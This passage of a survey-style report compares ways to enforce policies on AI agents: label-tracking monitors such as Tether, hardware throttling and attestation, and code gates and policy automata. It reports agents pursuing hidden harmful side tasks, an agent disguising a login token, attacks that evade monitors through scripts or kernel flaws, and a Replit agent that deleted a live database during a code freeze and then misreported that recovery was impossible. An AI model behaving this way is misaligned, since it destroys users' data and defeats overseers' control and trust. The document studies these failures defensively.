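Let $\sigma(f)$ be the label of file $f$, and let $T$ be the label of the agent's context, which starts at Public. Leaving aside an adjustment for the label of the destination folder, the main rules for spreading labels are

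$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{the agent reads } f:&\quad T\leftarrow \max(T,\sigma(f))\\
\text{the agent writes to } f:&\quad \sigma(f)\leftarrow \max(\sigma(f),T)\\
\text{a command copies } f \text{ to } g:&\quad \sigma(g)\leftarrow \sigma(f)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\max$ selects the more confidential of two labels. Copying a file doesn't change $T$, because the contents never enter the model's context. This slows the label explosion, since an agent can move confidential files and still be allowed to upload public ones.

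The policy can then restrict uploads with one rule. An agent may upload $f$ to an outside site only if

$$\max(T,\sigma(f))=\text{Public}.$$

In Sistla and colleagues' example, the file `servers.csv` contains a company's inventory and has the label Sensitive. The agent may use it for local checks but must not send it outside. It may, however, upload a status report, `report.txt`, to the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent runs three commands:

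| Command | Action inferred | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report to GitHub | Upload | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report to GitHub | Upload | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The two upload commands have the same text, so a Cedar rule that permits the first upload also permits the last, as does an OpenShell policy that allows access to the folder and the site. Tether blocks the last upload because the report's label has changed.

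The same rule covers indirect copying. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and copies that file over the report, each copy gets the inventory's label. If the agent prints the inventory on the screen and retypes it into a new file, $T$ is already Sensitive by the time the agent writes the file, so the new file is labeled Sensitive too. A copy of a public template stays Public, so the agent can still upload it. A Dogwood rule that blocked every file written after someone had read the inventory would block that copy too.

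A label doesn't depend on what the data looks like, so it still applies when the data is disguised, as OpenAI's long-running model disguised its login token. If a script scrambles a Secret file and saves the result, Tether infers that the result is a copy, so it is still Secret.

### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs and the running monitor use the same definition of the policy, so they can't end up with different versions. A general proof shows that adding a permissive rule can never cancel an existing refusal. Other proofs cover the 24-rule policy used in the tests. One shows that if the agent starts without Secret data, no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can bring any into its context. Testing couldn't establish this, because the number of possible sequences is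 unlimited.

However, the proofs take the inferred actions as given. If the inference step misses a copy, the destination keeps its Public label, and the monitor applies the rules correctly but to the wrong label. The researchers could only test the inference step rather than prove it correct. They generated chains of file operations, carried them out in many different ways, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones.

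The developers also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, attack the system on ten tasks. The first version's inference step missed hard links, which give one file a second name, and had other gaps. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. The test was small, but each successful attack exposed a specific bug that the developers could fix permanently. A successful attack on a classifier is much harder to trace to a cause.

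### The results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of software work in realistic production environments. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs, but also pursued a harmful side task in the adversarial runs. They used 199 adversarial and 218 harmless runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, and 145 adversarial and 1,372 harmless runs from LinuxArena. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's auto mode on the same runs, with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

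| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether blocked every attack. Auto mode missed attacks hidden in scripts, whose behaviour a reader can't determine from the command alone. Even when given the full policy, the classifier sometimes allowed requests to destinations it forbade. This is good evidence that a model applies explicit rules less reliably than a program does.

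However, three features of the test make Tether look better. The researchers refined the policy by running it on traces from the same benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the false-positive rates may be higher on new tasks. MonitoringBenchHonest has only four harmful side tasks, so its 199 attacks are variations on four goals. The comparison includes only runs that Tether can model, and leaves out attacks that only a reviewing model could recognise.

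Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50, the agent edited a protected file although its task didn't call for it, and in 7 it contacted a site that nobody had listed for the task. A person might reasonably want to be asked about those. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk. The search opens every file, including the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks what it does next. Sistla and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of monitoring by system calls.

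Tether blocked 4.7% of the harmless runs overall. Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so most of its blocks would still be false alarms. Asking the user instead of refusing would be less disruptive, but it would bring back the problem of users approving actions carelessly.

### What "in scope" leaves out

The perfect score applies only to attacks that Sistla and colleagues call "in scope", meaning runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. They excluded runs they couldn't replay faithfully, and two other groups that matter more.

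In one of these groups, the agent used something that Tether doesn't track, such as a database or a program that keeps running in the background. Tether can detect that a command has contacted a database, but it can't track which customer's record went where, so it can only forbid such actions altogether. Rules that forbid them could let Tether intercept another 36.3% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. But few companies could use an agent that isn't allowed to open a database. The shop's agent, for example, needs the order database for every refund.

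The other group of attacks breaks no rule about files, networks or permissions. If an agent's job is to edit a program, it can insert a flaw into that program without touching anything it shouldn't, and detecting the flaw requires understanding the code. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require this kind of judgement, and no monitor built on formal rules can handle them. Tether's result therefore supports using fixed rules to control where data goes, but gives little evidence about whether the agent's work is any good.

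A system can cover some of these cases by letting rules decide what they can and passing the rest to a model or a person. *Kairos*, the monitor that can hold an action's effects while the agent continues, works this way. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and its effects have to cross the machine's boundary as file or network operations. A written policy decides most of these operations, and a language model decides the rest.

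On AgentDojo, *Kairos* cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent finished 85.1% of harmless tasks, about as many as without protection. When the researchers removed the language model and refused everything the policy couldn't approve, attacks succeeded about equally often, but the agent finished only 42.7% of harmless tasks. Including the model therefore roughly doubled the number of harmless tasks finished, without a measurable loss of security. Because *Kairos* runs outside the virtual machine, it can't trace data that an agent deliberately encodes, whereas Tether's labels would follow that data.

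### What Tether depends on

Tether records what a command did, so it has more accurate information about the command's effects than any text filter does. Its only information about the user's intentions comes from the labels and lists that someone prepared for the task. The prototype can inspect the contents of unencrypted web requests, but it decrypts encrypted ones only for the simulated sites in the tests. Most real web traffic is encrypted, so a company would have to add a proxy to decrypt it.

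Tether can prevent file changes and network requests before they take effect. However, it cannot recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded, even if the same command later does something forbidden and Tether discards its file changes. The researchers also counted a run as allowed when the tracing timed out. A company that deployed Tether would have to decide whether to allow commands in that case too. The choice matters because the current tracing program is slow enough to have held up the experiments.

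For its guarantees to hold, all of the following have to work correctly:

- the kernel of the host's operating system
- the layer that traces system calls
- the driver for the disposable file layer
- the network proxy
- the step that infers actions from system calls
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime

The policy and the initial labels also have to be right. If nobody labels the customer list as Sensitive, Tether will let the agent upload it. The design's main achievement is that enforcement doesn't depend on the language model being right. Retraining the model, replacing it or tricking it with a planted instruction changes which commands the agent tries, but not the rules that apply to them.

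The host machine's administrator can switch Tether off. An agent should not be able to, because its commands run inside the disposable layer and the policy restricts attempts to gain administrator rights. FORGE is easier to remove because it runs inside the agent's program, where anyone who can edit the code can delete the wrappers. A company can bypass AWS's gateway, deliberately or by accident, by giving an agent direct access to a tool.

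The largest item in Tether's trusted base is the Linux kernel, which is many times larger than the operating system that Anderson considered too large to be shown correct. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel from their guarantees. An agent that found a flaw in the kernel could tamper with the tracing, the file layer and the monitor all at once.

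## The case for enforcement in hardware

An agent is useful because it can run commands, start programs and change files, but the software that restrains it, including Tether, also consists of programs and files, often on the same machine. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) describe such an agent as an insider threat that "runs in the same software stack as the constraints". They argue that the last check should be in the chip's circuits, where software can't change it.

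A chip has no information about refunds or customers, but it can control how fast a model runs. Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University published a design for such a control in July 2026. They reason that the danger from an AI system depends on both the quality and the speed of its work. Slowing the system gives people time to investigate, or forces whoever runs it to switch to a smaller, weaker model to maintain its speed. Because speed can be reduced gradually, while a permission can only be granted or refused, this control suits cases where nobody is sure that anything is wrong.

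### Slowing a model by limiting its memory

Large models usually run on GPUs, chips that can do arithmetic faster than their memory can supply the numbers. Data travels from the GPU's main memory through the L2 cache, which the whole chip shares, to a small, fast store in each core called shared memory. If any of these supplies data more slowly, the arithmetic units have to wait.

The effect depends on what the model is doing. When it processes a prompt, it handles many tokens at once and reuses the same numbers, so it needs a large cache that delivers quickly. When it writes a reply, it produces one token at a time and does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so the delay on each fetch matters more. The Princeton design has four controls:

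- **Cache size:** the chip stops putting new data into part of L2, so the model has to fetch the same numbers from main memory repeatedly.
- **Cache delay:** L2 holds each request for extra clock cycles before answering it.
- **Cache delivery rate:** L2 sends at most one response every few cycles.
- **Shared-memory access:** fewer of the 32 sections of shared memory can respond in the same cycle.

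The table gives results at the strongest setting, either one eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Control | Performance lost, processing the prompt | Performance lost, writing the reply | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache delivery rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
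| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | 0 |

About 10,000 flip-flops is a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Losing 80% of performance means taking five times as long, but slowing an agent that much requires two controls, a smaller cache and a cache delay. In a made-up example, a model spends 2 seconds on a prompt and 8 seconds on its reply. Cutting the cache size raises the prompt time to 10 seconds and hardly affects the reply time, so the total rises from 10 seconds to about 18. Adding the cache delay raises the total to about 50 seconds, if the two controls don't interfere.

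The shared-memory control settles at its new speed within about 5,000 clock cycles. The cache-size control takes about 80,000 cycles because the chip doesn't erase data already in the closed part of the cache. At the modelled chip's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is a mistake).

All these results come from a simulation of NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, and nobody has built a chip with the controls. Ma and Forzani simulated the main operations of three language models and added up the times. They expect similar results on newer GPUs because those have the same kinds of memory, though the exact figures may change. The simulation is good evidence that the controls would slow a model, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could get around them.

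The design assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, not even an attacker who controls all the software or has the chip in hand. The controls also have no software interface. A model could still try to rewrite its own low-level code to need less memory, but Ma and Forzani expect little gain from this because the code they simulated already adapts to the hardware.

Throttling a chip slows the model but doesn't change the text it produces, so it is more useful against a hacking campaign that lasts for hours than against one bad command. A command to delete a database may be only twenty tokens long, and the database server executes it at its usual speed. Someone with many throttled chips could also recover much of the lost output by running more copies of the model, although each copy would remain slow.

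### Proving which software is running

Hardware can also protect the software checks themselves. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine, so that even the operating system can't read or change them. It can also provide attestation, which is signed evidence of which software it contains. Attestation works in three steps:

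1. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a protected key. The manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for that key.
3. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they expected.

This works for large models too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the protected area on Blackwell chips can extend across several linked GPUs, which release their encryption keys only after attestation succeeds. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published four months earlier, Ansari (2026) considered the restriction to single GPUs the technology's central limitation.

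Attestation can support enforcement if other systems require it. The online shop's payment provider, for example, could reject refund requests from any machine that can't prove it is running the shop's refund rules. An agent that replaced the rules would then lose access to the money.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version for people who use someone else's agent and have only the developer's word that it has a guardrail. The developer puts a public program $f$, which contains the guardrail, in a trusted execution environment and loads the private agent into it. When a user sends a request $x$ and gets a reply $r$, the hardware signs a document containing

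$$m=\text{Hash}(f),\qquad d=\text{Hash}(x,r).$$

The user can compute both values independently. If the developer has changed the guardrail, $m$ will not match, and if someone has changed the reply afterwards, $d$ will not match. The check detected all 210 of the researchers' attempts to tamper with the code, the document or the reply. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer, and the server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

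The proof shows only that the guardrail ran, so the verdict could still be wrong. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 recognised 54% of unsafe content, and a valid proof could accompany any of the content it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and search for prompts that get past it. The test system ran Llama Guard through an outside service, which users still had to trust. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as showing that a system is safe.

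They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the protected area might bypass the guardrail there. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal this, because it describes the software at launch and doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug. Their solution is to let developers add only prompts, not programs, so a coding agent would have to run its commands elsewhere.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence depends on a sound trusted execution environment, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the hardware vendor's own attestation service. The trusted base also includes some powerful software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the virtual machine using an NVIDIA GPU has full privileges to configure the GPU.

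Someone with physical access to the machine is harder to stop. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports an attack that defeated the latest protections of all three main chipmakers. Intel (2025) says its protections are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Trusted execution environments therefore protect better against a remote attacker or an agent than against the machine's owner.

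### Trackers, licences and off-switches

Governments are also interested in hardware because they want to control who can use advanced chips and for what. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms for this purpose. Most of those that are ready now, such as cloud billing records and export controls, monitor computing or restrict access to it administratively. Off-switches and remote slowdown still need research and development.

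Location tracking is closer to everyday use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after $t$ seconds is at most

$$\frac{ct}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that on November 30, NVIDIA began requiring some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that checks locations partly by such delays. This shows where a chip is, but doesn't restrict what an agent does with it.

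*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes restricting the chip itself by spreading thousands of small security blocks across it. As Ansari describes the design, each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops that circuitry until it receives a new signed licence. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for defences against physical attacks.

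Licences solve a problem that also affects the Princeton design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it, and so can block any "stop" signal. Ma and Forzani suggest that a trusted authority could trigger the slowdown with a signed message, but a signature only prevents forgery and doesn't ensure that the message arrives. A chip that slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence avoids this weakness, because blocking messages only slows it. But such a chip fails closed, so an outage at the licensing authority could slow every chip that depends on it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, replies that chips can check licences offline and that people can deliver new ones by hand.

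### What should trigger the slowdown

A hospital's model and a hacker's model can run the same calculations, so the chip can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Ma and Forzani tried the Princeton controls on six ordinary GPU programs, including scientific and graphics software, and most slowed far less than the language models did. The exception was a simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. These results suggest that a company could slow AI without stopping other work on the same chip, but not that it could slow only dangerous AI.

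The decision therefore has to come from a detector, such as an activation probe. Ma and Forzani reply that detection is a separate problem and that their controls would work with any detector. They also argue that a graded response suits an uncertain detector, since a false alarm only slows harmless work. This is reasonable, but the three cache controls affect the whole chip, so one suspicious conversation could slow every other request the inference engine is processing. The shared-memory control can apply to individual cores, but it would help only if the engine kept the suspicious work on those cores.

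The detector must also be as hard to reach as the controls, and Ma and Forzani require the trigger to stay in the same protected part of the system. Today's probes run in software, so an agent that took over the machine might disable the probe, and nothing would then trigger the throttle even though it still worked. The researchers suggest that a future chip could run the detector, but this depends on progress in interpreting models.

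### Who would hold the trigger

Whoever can slow or stop chips remotely gains power over everyone who uses them. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a permanent flaw that users can't control. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, which someone with a stolen kill-switch key could disrupt.

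Ansari also objects that a few countries, above all the United States, would gain power over everyone who imports their chips, and that governments could use this power to suppress research or protect established companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, can't remotely switch off a country's reactors.

Supporters propose dividing the power. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests that a chip's use could require approval from several independent bodies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the same rules normally apply to every chip, so that whoever sets them couldn't easily single out one company. Ansari considers joint approval of training runs speculative, because there is no prototype and nobody has settled what happens when one party doesn't respond.

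The objection is strongest when an outsider controls the mechanism. A company that throttles its own agents on its own chips gives no government new power, though it must protect the key from thieves and its own staff. That arrangement could help with a misbehaving agent, but not with a company that deliberately misuses AI.

### Older chips and reluctant manufacturers

No existing chip has the Princeton controls, and adding them requires new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, on-chip metering of computation, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into widespread use. That is a long wait when agents are changing so quickly. Ma and Forzani tried to shorten it by reusing familiar circuits. Their cache-size control, for example, resembles one that Intel already uses to divide a cache between programs. Existing GPUs can lower their clock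 speeds, but that slows other programs more, and software controls it.

Gomes replies that new chips gradually replace old ones, and compares the transition to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals over several years. The comparison works for harm that accumulates, because each replacement helps a little, but less well for an attacker, who can choose an older chip. A company that wants to restrain its own agents has an easier task, because it decides which chips they run on.

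Gomes considers adoption by chipmakers a bigger obstacle than the engineering. The debate over location tracking illustrates this. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to a congressman, NVIDIA representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

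### What a hardware check depends on

A throttle receives only a command to change speed, and a trusted execution environment receives the program it has to measure, so neither has any information about what a user wanted. A throttle can delay all of a model's work but can't single out one tool call. Attestation can keep keys or access from unapproved software, but it can't prevent bad decisions by software that passes the check.

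Both depend on the chip's design, its manufacture and the secrecy of its keys. Ansari thinks governments pose a more serious threat by inserting a backdoor during design or production than by attacking finished chips. A well-equipped laboratory can alter a single chip, but altering thousands is implausibly expensive, whereas one backdoor would affect a whole production run. He therefore recommends making chips that reveal tampering to inspectors rather than trying to make chips that nobody can tamper with.

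If these assumptions hold, neither an agent nor an administrator can switch off the throttle through software. The holder of the trigger can still switch it off, and the owner can move the work to a chip that has no throttle. Mistakes in hardware are also harder to correct than mistakes in software. If the signature method built into a chip's circuits becomes insecure, the owner may have to replace the chip.

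## Which requirements can be written as rules, and which need judgement

The online shop wants its agent to get a manager's approval for refunds above 200 euros and to treat upset customers kindly. A program can check the refund limit by comparing two numbers. Nobody can write kindness as a formula, so a person or a trained model has to judge it.

Engineers who build policy modules usually have requirements like the refund limit in mind, and they want a guarantee that no agent can break them. Those who build classifiers and reviewing models think more about requirements like kindness. They argue that nobody can specify most harms in advance, so a system that enforces only written rules will let most of them through. Both sides are often right about their own examples, but it is difficult to decide how to treat a particular requirement.

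### Strict and fuzzy requirements

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) offers a way to sort requirements. It surveys what different professions mean by "policy" and compares policies on three points. The first is the definition, which can be strict enough for a formal language or fuzzy enough to need ordinary words. The second is enforcement, which can be hard, meaning that software always gives the same verdict on the same facts, or soft, meaning that a model decides and may be wrong. The third is where in the stack the enforcement happens.

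| Requirement | Definition | Suitable enforcement | Typical place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the words on this list | Strict | Hard: software compares the text with the list | Text filter |
| Don't produce hate speech | Fuzzy | Soft: a trained classifier scores the text | Text filter |
| Don't flatter the user | Fuzzy | Soft: software nudges the model's activations away from flattery | Inside the model |
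| Don't change this database | Strict | Hard: access control refuses the command | Between the agent and the database |

A company can use a word list and a hate-speech classifier together, because they catch different things. No hard method exists for preventing flattery, and Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement as the best anyone can do. Chatbots that encouraged users' delusions have put lives at risk, which makes a guarantee more desirable but doesn't make flattery any easier to define.

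Mistakes happen when the type of enforcement doesn't suit the requirement. If a hard rule is used for a requirement that needs judgement, a word filter might block a programmer's question about killing a process. Baracaldo worries more about the opposite mistake, enforcing a requirement loosely when software could have enforced it strictly.

### Rules that exist only in a prompt

The most common version of that mistake is to write the rule into the model's instructions and do nothing else to enforce it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because it amounts to asking the model nicely not to delete the database. It is popular because it works, or seems to work, for any requirement that someone can put into words.

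Her main example is from July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live production database. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after repeated instructions to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

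Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. Its chief executive said, in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, that this would "prevent this categorically". That is a reasonable description of a hard rule, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands the freeze. But the separation is less flexible than the instruction was. An agent that has to repair live data needs access to it, and the company then needs a more detailed rule. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor later wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

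Baracaldo also cites more systematic evidence. In one study, researchers exposed agents to ordinary errors, such as a missing file, and the agents took dangerous actions, such as getting around access controls, in 64.7% of the affected runs. In another, an attack called FragFuse defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts. It also defeated three systems that use language models to check agents' actions, so the weakness isn't confined to agents that enforce their own rules. She doesn't object to describing the rules in a prompt to help the agent plan, but she objects to treating that guidance as enforcement.

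### Code checks that helped agents finish their work

Hard rules can stop agents from doing their jobs, as FORGE's policies did on the AgentDojo benchmark. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) show that such rules can also help agents do their jobs. They used the simulated airline in $\tau^2$-Bench, whose tools carry out any properly formed command. If an agent asks to cancel a ticket against the airline's policy, the tool cancels it and reports success. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had returned an error.

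The researchers put small pieces of code, which they call gates, in front of the tools:

$$g(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database})\rightarrow\{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}.$$

A gate reads the current records, applies one rule, and changes nothing. Four gates covered cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and attempts to change a record the agent hadn't read. When a gate rejects a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead.

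With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks on all five tries, up from 8%.

The gain came mostly from the tasks where a gate rejected something. Gates fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 percentage points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting the two by their share of tasks gives the total:

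$$0.52\times 19.2+0.48\times 5.0\approx 12.4\ \text{points}.$$

A rule can work better than more careful reading, as one task shows. The customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate checks the booking itself instead of relying on what the customer says.

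GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once, so the true gain could be close to zero. Both models are well behind the best current ones, which may break fewer rules even without the gates. The gates would still block the violations that remained.

The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly, while 40 of the 42 calls rejected by the baggage gate were legitimate. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, and removing any other gate did not, so the experiment is evidence for only one well-written rule.

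The gates didn't help elsewhere. In the simulated shop, where the tools already block forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a bug in a gate. On BFCL, a test of whether models call functions correctly, the gate never fired in 200 tasks. Even in the airline tasks, a rejection didn't always lead to a better plan. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times.

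A separate test suggests that badly fitted rules can stop an agent from completing permitted work. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, ran an existing set of code guards on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 as the agent. Success on requests the agent had to refuse rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, but success on permitted changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. Code checks can therefore raise or lower the amount of work an agent finishes, depending on how accurately they are written.

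### How much of a policy code can check

Kang and colleagues also sorted every requirement in the written policies of the benchmark's three simulated businesses by the information needed to check it. The arguments of the tool call were enough to check 14 of the airline's 43 requirements, none of the shop's 28, and one of the phone company's 50.

Rules can cover more requirements than these counts suggest, because the counts are for code that can read only the call itself. Reddy and colleagues' gates also read the database. Of the shop's 28 requirements, 14 depend only on records, such as whether an order is still pending or whether a gift card has enough money on it. Most of the others depend on the conversation, for example on whether the customer clearly agreed to the change.

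A company can turn some requirements that need judgement into rules by changing its product. For example, if it adds a "confirm" button, software can check for a click instead of deciding whether "sure, whatever" counts as consent. The phone company has less room to do this. More than half of its requirements concern the order of steps, and many of the steps happen on the customer's own phone, where the agent has to rely on what the customer reports.

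*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that divides the work along these lines. Code checks what the records can establish, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. In a test on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rates were:

| Check before each change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Agent told to reconsider every change once | 50% |
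| Model's answers only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and model | 72% |

The control in the second row shows that a chance to reconsider did not help this agent on its own. Code accounted for most of the improvement. The last two rows differ by only two tasks in a single run, so the table can't show whether the model added anything to the code. Another agent, gpt-oss-120b, did benefit from a chance to reconsider, gaining as much from that alone as from the full system.

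The developers then examined 101 incorrect calls and found that 42 passed every one of their questions. They had drawn the questions from the company's policy and not from the customer's request, so an agent could follow every company rule and still book the wrong flight.

### A model writes the policy and an automaton enforces it

The user's request differs every time, so nobody can write rules for it in advance. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang et al., 2026) instead has a language model write new rules for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Sending money is right for this task, but it would be theft if the user had only asked for a summary of his inbox. A permanent rule about payments would therefore either block the refund or allow the theft.

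Before the agent starts, the policy-writing model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It receives no emails or web pages, so text planted in them can't influence the initial policy. For the refund, a simplified policy could be

$$\text{list\_transactions}@p\ \cdot\ \text{send\_money}(\text{to}=t.\text{sender},\ \text{amount}=t.\text{amount}),\quad t\in p.$$

The dot means "then", and $@p$ stores last week's transactions under the name $p$. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. In the starting state, the agent may only list the transactions. In the next state, the agent may make one payment that matches a transaction $t$ on the list. After that, the automaton blocks everything, including a second refund.

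A small change to such a policy can let a thief steal much more. The recipient and the amount must both match the same past transaction, so a thief who sent the user one cent and then hijacked the agent can get back only that cent. If the policy checked the recipient and the amount separately, he could receive the largest sum that anyone had sent the user.

Some tasks need a more flexible policy. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and has the model fill it after the agent fetches the list. If the user wants a summary emailed to a colleague, the policy can fix the recipient in code and have a model check whether the text is a faithful summary. The model can still be fooled into approving a bad summary, but the email can only go to that colleague.

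Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent and could fool every such check. Sapien's policies still ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, twice as many as the list. With Sapien's policies, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks than without a policy. FORGE's fixed policies reduced task completion far more on AgentDojo, though with different agents.

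The main drawback is slower execution. With a policy, the average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without one.

Most of the successful attacks, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of some text. For example, a hijacked agent that writes up interview feedback can change a rejection to a "strong hire" in the file it is supposed to edit. On Toolathlon, such attacks make up roughly 30% of the full set, close to the share of runs that Tether's developers thought formal rules could not cover. Benchmark designers chose these attacks, so the share in practice could be quite different. Still, a better policy language probably would not prevent such attacks.

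Sapien's automaton guarantees that the agent follows the policy, but the policy's definitions come from a model that can misread the request, so the policy may not be the one the user wanted. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the policy blocked the right action.

### A model judges each step of a fixed workflow

In Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide system, the procedure is fixed and a model judges whether the agent has followed it. A language model first turned the company's written policy into a graph of steps, which the researchers checked by hand and then froze. For an overdue phone bill, the agent has to confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait until the customer accepts it, take the payment, and check that the bill now counts as paid.

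Each time the customer writes, a second model starts from the last recorded position in the graph. It checks whether the conversation and tool results satisfy each step, stops at the first unfinished one, and gives it to the agent as the next task. A customer's claim of eligibility doesn't count until a tool result confirms it. Ordinary code stores the position, so it isn't lost in a long conversation.

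With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the agent solved 61% of the phone-company tasks on all four tries, up from 19%, and 62% of the airline tasks, up from 46%. The result for the shop tasks hardly changed, probably because the shop's policy has few steps that must happen in a fixed order.

Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on 40 phone-company tasks. The plain agent solved 25% of the tasks on all four tries. Putting the whole workflow in the agent's prompt raised this to 32.5%. Adding a second model raised it to 35% when that model had only the original policy text, and to 67.5% when it had the workflow. On the shop's tasks, putting the workflow in the agent's prompt lowered the figure from 57.5% to 35%. These results are better evidence against prompt-only rules than a deleted database, because they compare the same rules in the agent's prompt and in a second model.

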